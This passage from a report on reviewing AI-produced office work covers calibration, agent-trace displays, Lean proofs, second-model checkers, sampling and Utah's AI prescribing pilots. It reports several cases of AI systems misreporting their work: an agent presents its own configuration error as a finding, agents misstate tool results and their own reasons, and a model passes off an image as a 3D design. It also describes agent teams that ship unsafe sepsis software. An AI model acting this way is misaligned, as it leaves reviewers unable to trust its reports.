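A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. If only 70% are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Calibration alone does not tell a reviewer what to check. Suppose a tool makes 100 statements of law, 12 of which are wrong, and labels every one "88% confident". The labels are perfectly calibrated, but they are all the same, so a lawyer with time to check 20 statements would have to choose blindly and would find two or three of the errors on average.

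Suppose a tool labels 80 of 100 statements "95% confident" and the other 20 "60% confident". If it is calibrated, the first group contains 4 errors and the second contains 8. A lawyer with time to check only 20 statements can check the doubtful ones and find 8 of the 12 errors. For this to work, the confidence figures have to be accurate and generally lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

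The tool could also withhold answers when its confidence is low. If it withheld the 20 doubtful statements, the error rate among the statements it gave would fall from 12% to 5%. But the lawyer would have to research all 20 points without the tool, including 12 that it would have got right. The 4 remaining errors would also be harder to suspect, since the tool presents them as nearly certain.

People do not always use confidence figures well. Accuracy estimates helped physicians in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial. But in the study by Buçinca and colleagues, workers did no better with a version that displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure than with an explanation alone.

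There is little public evidence on how well current models' confidence matches their accuracy in office work. The nearest test is a physics task described by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research. An agent must estimate how a sample of unknown material conducts and stores heat, giving a range for each quantity that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The simulator it uses may leave out some of the real physics. In that situation, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models became reliable only at their highest reasoning settings.

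The best models only sometimes recognise that their tools are misleading them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on those models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A system that mistakes its own error for a finding is unlikely to report low confidence in it.

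Neither result gives a law firm a number it could rely on. A model might be well calibrated about heat conduction but overconfident about leases, and the firm could find out only by comparing the model's stated confidence with what its lawyers find when they check.

### Records of an agent's steps

An agent usually leaves a record of what it did, called a trace, which may include its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the pages it visited. A reviewer can in principle read the trace and find the step that went wrong.

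Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft whose agent can browse websites and run code.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The trace contained a lot of information, and participants found it repetitive and hard to return to after working on something else. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust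 it anyway.

The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A citation display gave a short text description of the answer, with links to supporting screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could still open the full trace.

| Display | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time per task |
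|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so some of these differences may be due to the difficulty of the questions. Still, the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in any step, and a summary of the plan leaves out the details that would reveal it. Some people also accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence, even when they had not looked at all of it.

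For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant screenshot and trace line. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the old one, a difference that chance could easily explain. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. They were also more confident with the new display, especially when they were mistaken. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

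The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught 54% of the errors either way. The two additional correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer right answers. The study had only 12 participants, so the new display could still be better or worse at exposing errors than this suggests, but the results show no sign that it helped people catch them.

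One likely reason is that the display relied on the agent's own account. The researchers prepared it by hand from the trace, and if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. "It just seems like it's 100% confident," one participant said of the ticks. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can also misreport what their tools returned and can give reasons for their actions that aren't the real ones.

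Reviewers therefore need evidence that does not come from the agent. In the first study, a participant ordering pizza read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. A display that drew on the cart itself would have exposed the mistake without anyone having to read the trace.

Participants in the third study could also use a web browser to do parts of the task themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in ordinary work, so the new display might help more there, or its green ticks might do more harm.

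The list of assumptions may be the most promising part of the design. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants in the first study noticed. Nothing in the answer would have prompted participants to ask where the family lived. Listing the assumption makes this kind of omission visible. Participants praised the feature, but the researchers did not test its effect separately from the rest of the display.

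### Software tests and proofs

For some kinds of work, a program can find errors for the reviewer. For example, a test for a function that sorts invoices by date might give it invoices from March, January and February, and fail unless they come out in date order. The function could pass this test and still fail when an invoice has no date.

The same model often writes both the code and the tests, so a misunderstanding can appear in both. If the accounts department wants invoices sorted by due date, but the model interprets "date" as the issue date, its tests will check for the wrong order and the code will pass them all.

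A mathematical proof can cover every possible case, and a computer can check the proof if a person or AI system writes it in the programming language Lean. A small core program accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and earlier results. The author's reputation and fluency don't affect the result, and the check fails if a step is missing.

This works because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Fok and Weld give the example of coloring a network of points with three colors so that no two connected points match. Finding such a coloring can require an enormous search, but a program can check one just by confirming that the two ends of each connection differ. Similarly, an AI may need days to find a proof that Lean can check far more quickly.

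A failed check rules out only the answer that was checked. If the proposed coloring breaks the rule, another coloring might still work. Similarly, a false citation does not prove that the client must stay in the lease.

Lean can also be used to prove that a program does what its author specified, but then someone has to write the specification. For the invoice function, an obvious specification is:

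*For every list of invoices, the output is in date order.*

If a specification requires only that a function return a list of invoices in date order, a function that deletes all the invoices and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list counts as ordered. Lean would accept the proof, and the proof would be correct. The specification also needs to require that the output contain exactly the same invoices as the input. Even then, it doesn't settle whether the accounts department meant the date of issue or the due date.

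With a formal proof, the reviewer can therefore read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses, instead of following a proof that may run to thousands of lines. The reviewer also has to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions, since Lean lets authors leave placeholders for steps they haven't proved. This is usually much less work, but it takes someone who knows both the formal language and what the users want.

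Nobody can write a Lean proof that the client may safely leave the lease, because words such as "reasonable" have no agreed mathematical definition. But software can look up every case the memo cites, compare each quotation with the judgment and calculate whether the client gave enough notice. The lawyer can then spend the 20 minutes judging whether the cases support the argument, which a program cannot settle.

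### A second AI as a checker

A firm could also have a second AI model review the memo, as the software company that He and colleagues studied came to do with most of its code changes. This is cheap, and the second model can read all nine pages just as thoroughly every time.

A second model catches fewer of the first model's errors if it tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose 2% of memos contain a serious error and the second model misses 10% of errors, whatever their cause. Then 0.2% of memos go out with a serious error. If instead half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and the second model misses all of those and 10% of the rest, the figure is 1.1%.

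The two models are likely to share errors. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, so a popular misconception about lease law may appear in all of them. The two models may also receive the same incomplete file, in which case neither can account for a lease amendment that someone forgot to upload. They presumably share even more errors when the checker is another copy of the model that wrote the memo.

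A model may also judge its own work too favorably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch AI published in November, Hong (2026) reports further tests of models on the work of Epoch's staff. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason not to let a model approve its own memos. It is weaker evidence about using a model from another company as the checker, since that model might not share this preference but could still make the same errors.

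How easily a checker finds errors also depends on what it can see. A second model that read only GPT-6 Astra's report on its faulty experiment would have found a clear result and little reason to question it. If it had also seen the individual runs, it might have noticed that the failed ones had hit their output limit.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a case in which GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D design of a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A checker that looked only at the picture would have approved the work. The Center built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications, as a client would, but concludes that human judges are still necessary.

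A useful checker therefore needs something the first model did not have, such as access to the case database or a separate copy of the client's file. It should also report what it checked, because "no problems found" could mean that it opened all fourteen cases or only that the memo read well. The AI agent in *Who Checks the Citations?* had the most trouble with misrepresentations of what a case said, so a clean report from such a tool is least informative about these errors, which also take a lawyer longest to find.

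The lawyer may also skim the memo after seeing in that report that a second model has approved it. Breast-screening readers found far fewer of the cancers an AI had failed to flag when they worked with it than when they worked alone. If the lawyer relies on the second model in a similar way, the firm will have replaced a human check with an automated one while believing that it has both.

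## How can an organisation make sign-off mean something?

A lawyer's click on "approve" doesn't show whether anyone opened the fourteen cases in the lease memo. An organisation can make sign-off mean more by deciding what reviewers must check, giving them the means to check it, and measuring how many errors they find. Researchers have tested few of these practices on office work, so the case for most of them rests on arithmetic or on experience in other settings.

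### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues argue that, for oversight to be effective, an organisation has to explicitly assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. A reviewer at the law firm needs enough time, the right expertise, access to the evidence and the power to reject a memo. A lawyer who lacks any of these is less likely to catch an error and harder to blame for missing it.

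When a lawyer has time to check only three of six memos, the firm can add time or people, or it can send three memos out unreviewed and tell the clients. If it asks the lawyer to sign all six anyway, it has still chosen to review less, but its records will show six reviews.

An organisation can limit each person's sign-off to the work they have the expertise and access to check. For example, a property specialist could approve the property sections of a memo and pass the paragraph on tax to a colleague.

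The firm can test whether its lawyers are able to reject memos by counting how often they do. Suppose 2% of memos contain a serious error and the lawyers catch 70% of those. They should then reject about seven memos in 500, and the chance that they reject none is less than one in a thousand. If they have rejected none, the tool may be much better than the firm thinks. Otherwise, the lawyers aren't checking the memos or don't feel free to reject them.

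Reviewers also have to stay capable of the work. Mitchell and colleagues advise organisations that deploy AI to train reviewers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them, and preserve the skills they need to do the task themselves. To preserve those skills, a law firm might have each reviewer write a few memos a month without AI. These measures address known problems, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help reviewers catch more errors in AI-written work.

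Finally, the reviewer should write down what they did and did not check. For the lease memo, the lawyer might write that they opened all fourteen cases and checked the quotations against them, but did not look for later rulings or review the paragraph on tax. A partner who sends the memo out knowing this should answer for an error in the tax paragraph.

A lawyer could abuse such notes by listing nearly everything as unchecked, so the firm would need to set the minimum that must be checked for each kind of document. A note also can't reduce a lawyer's duty to a court. The argument for these notes is that they are fair and clear, but it is unknown whether they reduce errors.

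### Which outputs to review

Few organisations can check everything this carefully. Reviewing an output is worth the cost if

p × d × L > C

As before, p is the probability of a serious error, d the catch rate and L the loss from a missed error, while C is the cost of the review. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the error probability above which a review pays for itself:

p > C ÷ (d × L)

Suppose the firm also uses AI to write routine letters to tenants. A wrong letter costs $2,000. A lawyer takes three minutes to review each letter, which costs $10, and catches 70% of the errors. The threshold is 10 ÷ (0.7 × 2,000), or about 0.7%. The lease memo has a possible loss of $50,000 and takes 20 minutes to check, which costs about $67, so its threshold is about 0.2%.

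A low catch rate raises the threshold. If the reviewer has no access to the tenancy records and catches only 10% of the errors in the letters, the threshold rises to 5%. If the error rate is below 5%, the reviews cost more than the harm they prevent. The firm should then give the reviewer the records or stop the reviews, and if it stops them, it should also take the reviewer's name off the letters.

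An average error rate can hide the outputs that most need checking. Suppose the firm sends 1,000 letters a month, and 100 of them announce rent increases. If 4% of those are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the rest, the overall rate is about 0.6%, just under the threshold. Reviewing every letter would cost $10,000 and prevent about $8,100 of losses. Reviewing only the rent increases would cost $1,000 and prevent $5,600.

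The rule leaves out the cost of false alarms. If reviewers query 5% of correct letters and each query costs $20 to resolve, a review costs about $11 and the threshold rises to 0.8%. The loss also has to include harm to the tenant or client, or the firm will review too little. Some harms don't fit the formula well, so a firm that might wrongly evict a family should probably have someone check the notice even if the expected loss in dollars is small.

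### Sampling the outputs that nobody reviews

To use the rule, the firm needs to know how often the tool is wrong, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of its outputs. If 300 randomly chosen letters contain no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because if 1% of letters were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). For any sample with no errors, dividing three by the number of outputs checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence level.

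With a threshold of 0.7%, a sample of 300 letters would be too small to justify leaving the rest unreviewed. The firm would need about 420 letters without an error, assuming the check finds every error in the sample. If it finds only 70% of them, the firm would need about 600, so it makes sense to spend longer on a sampled letter than on a routine review.

The firm also has to choose the letters at random. A lawyer who picks out the odd-looking ones will learn little about errors that look normal, as most hallucinations do. The result applies only to future letters that resemble the sampled ones. A new model, a new template or a change in the law can make last month's result useless, so the firm should take a fresh sample after any such change.

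Regularly checking a small sample can reveal a sudden rise in errors, though not always quickly. If the share of letters with errors jumps to 5% and a lawyer thoroughly checks 20 letters a week, the chance of finding at least one error is 64% in the first week and 87% by the end of the second.

### Utah's staged review of prescriptions

Utah is trying a similar approach in medicine. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photos of their faces, and the system chooses from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

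| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Second | About 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| Third | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

Acne creams suit this approach because a poor choice usually does limited harm. Patients also check in weekly, and those who aren't improving move to a human clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These check-ins should reveal some errors even if no physician reviewed the prescription.

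The first stage can expose a system that fails often, but not one that makes a rare and dangerous mistake. If the system makes no serious errors with 100 patients, the state can be 95% confident only that such errors affect fewer than 3% of patients. If it also makes none with the next 500, that limit falls to 0.5%.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they saw the recommendation before deciding, some of that agreement may be deference. An organisation that copies Utah's stages could have physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. It should also relax review only when the measured error rate is low enough, since the number of patients treated is not a sufficient reason by itself.

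Much of the evidence will come from the company, Nolla. Its chief medical adviser is one of the physicians who oversee the pilot, and KSL reports that the company sends the state monthly figures on patients served and outcomes observed. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside auditors whom the state has vetted.

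The same contract makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring the system. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Unlike the terms of many general-purpose AI tools, this preserves whatever claim a harmed patient already has against the company, though it doesn't create any new liability.

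Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic shows why moving through the stages quickly may be unwise. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%.

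In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, but if only a tenth of the disagreements were errors, the error rate would be 0.9%. If each error caused a $2,000 loss, that rate would be high enough to justify a $10 review of every recommended renewal.

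Utah's AI office has begun an independent review of the results of the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

### Planting errors to test the review

Sampling measures how often the tool is wrong. An organisation can measure how often reviewers notice by planting known errors. Suppose someone at the law firm adds 40 errors to a month's drafts and the reviewers catch 28. Their catch rate is about 70%, although with so few errors the true figure could be from about 55% to 82%. If the same reviewers also found 14 real errors that month, the drafts probably contained about 20, of which about 6 got through.

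Planting errors works only if they are as hard to find as the real ones. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues showed that people catch typos far more often than errors that take some understanding to notice, so a firm that planted only misspelled names would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It could instead reuse errors from earlier drafts, including citations of real cases that did not support the argument.

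Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and, before a document leaves the firm, remove any that the reviewers missed. The reviewers should know that errors are being planted, and the firm should use the results first to examine their workload and tools. If all of its lawyers catch only 30% of misused cases, the cause is unlikely to be one careless person.

Airport security uses a similar method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, which tests the screeners and gives them practice at spotting things they rarely see. Planted errors might help office reviewers in the same way when real errors are rare. But they also make errors more common, so a firm that plants them for only one month may measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers achieve the rest of the year.

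### When a second reader helps

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, their misses are often related. Suppose 20% of errors are impossible for either reviewer to find, perhaps because both lack access to the right database, and each catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they miss about 21%.

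A second read is also harder to justify on cost, because the first reviewer has already caught most of the errors. For the tenant letters, a second $10 review would be worthwhile only if more than 2.4% of the original letters were wrong. If the two reviewers share blind spots, as in the example above, that threshold rises to 5.7%. Second reads therefore make most sense when outputs are often wrong or an error could cause a large loss.

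The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and should ideally have different expertise or sources, so that the two reads are independent. Mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read a scan twice, but one person is likely to miss the same things both times.

Two reviewers may also take less care because each expects the other to find the errors. If each then catches only 50% of the errors, together they will miss 25% even if their misses are unrelated. One careful reviewer would miss 30%, only slightly more.

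### Giving one person the responsibility and the power

Experiments on AI agents show how a shared task can leave nobody looking after the result. For one task in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

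In some runs, one agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models studied, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models.

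The agents' transcripts suggest that the gap arose because the Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that some common remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review one another's work, telling reviewers to look specifically for safety problems, and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Naming a lead without the document helped on most models but was less reliable.

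The same combination worked best in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. The gaps there were smaller, from 3 to 17 points, and diffused responsibility did not explain them as clearly.

This evidence is about outcomes, but it comes from teams of AI agents, all of them Claude models. Agents may stay within their assigned tasks because they were trained to follow instructions closely, whereas people may do so to avoid annoying a colleague. Still, the junior lawyer in the Kansas case was in a similar position, since he answered for a whole brief but had only a small part in it.

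A law firm could try the same remedy by naming one lawyer to answer for each memo, giving that lawyer the power to stop it, and writing down what must be true before it goes out. Without the power to stop the memo, naming a lawyer would only make it easier to blame someone.

### Asking people to explain what they sign

An organisation can also ask the person who signs to show that they understand the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 edition to include a video of an author explaining it. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, an author may use AI but can submit at most five papers, which are public and carry the author's name.

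A law firm could ask the reviewer to explain a memo to a colleague for two minutes without reading from it. A lawyer who can't say why the client may leave the lease has probably not reviewed the argument. But a lawyer could explain the argument well without knowing that one of the cases is invented. Unlike a video, which could follow a script that an AI wrote, a conversation lets the colleague ask questions. It is too early to know whether STOC's rule will improve the papers.

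The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of a widely used operating system, holds the person who submits AI-assisted code fully responsible for it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. The project's written guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents to add this line and requires the person submitting the change to review all the AI-generated code and sign it off themselves.

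The line mainly certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, so it does not by itself show that the code works. The guidance makes clear who is answerable, but it gives contributors no extra time or tools for checking. That is reasonable for contributors who can wait to submit code until it is ready. An employer that adopted the same rule would also have to let its programmers miss a deadline to finish checking.

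### Logs and error reports

When a wrong memo gets out, the firm needs to know how it happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an auditable chain of records from the source data through the AI's recommendation to the decision, the action and its effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The log should include what the reviewer saw, opened, changed or rejected, and whether anyone overruled them.

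Such a log can protect the reviewer, for example by showing that the lawyer rejected the memo and a manager released it anyway. It can also reveal a problem before any harm occurs, such as one person approving forty memos in ten minutes. But if the firm judges its lawyers by how many sources they open, some will open sources without reading them.

Logs show what people did, but a person often has to point out that something went wrong. A lawyer may realise a week after signing a memo that they misread a case, and may keep quiet if admitting it could cost them their job. To encourage people to report mistakes, American aviation lets pilots report safety incidents to a confidential programme run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though this protection does not cover accidents.

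The law firm could similarly promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake. It would still have to tell the client and pay for the loss, so it would remain accountable. The promise should not protect a lawyer who deliberately skipped a required check or lied about how an error happened.

Reviewers should also report the errors they catch. If each lawyer quietly removes the invented cases they find, the firm may never notice that the tool invents them mostly in tax memos, and the provider will not hear about it either.

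For AI-assisted office work, the case for no-blame reporting rests on reasoning and the example of aviation. The effect of such reporting is also hard to measure, because an increase in reports could mean that people are making more mistakes or admitting more of them. Sampling and planted errors can help tell these apart. If reports double while the sampled error rate and the reviewers' catch rate stay the same, the lawyers are probably admitting more of their mistakes.
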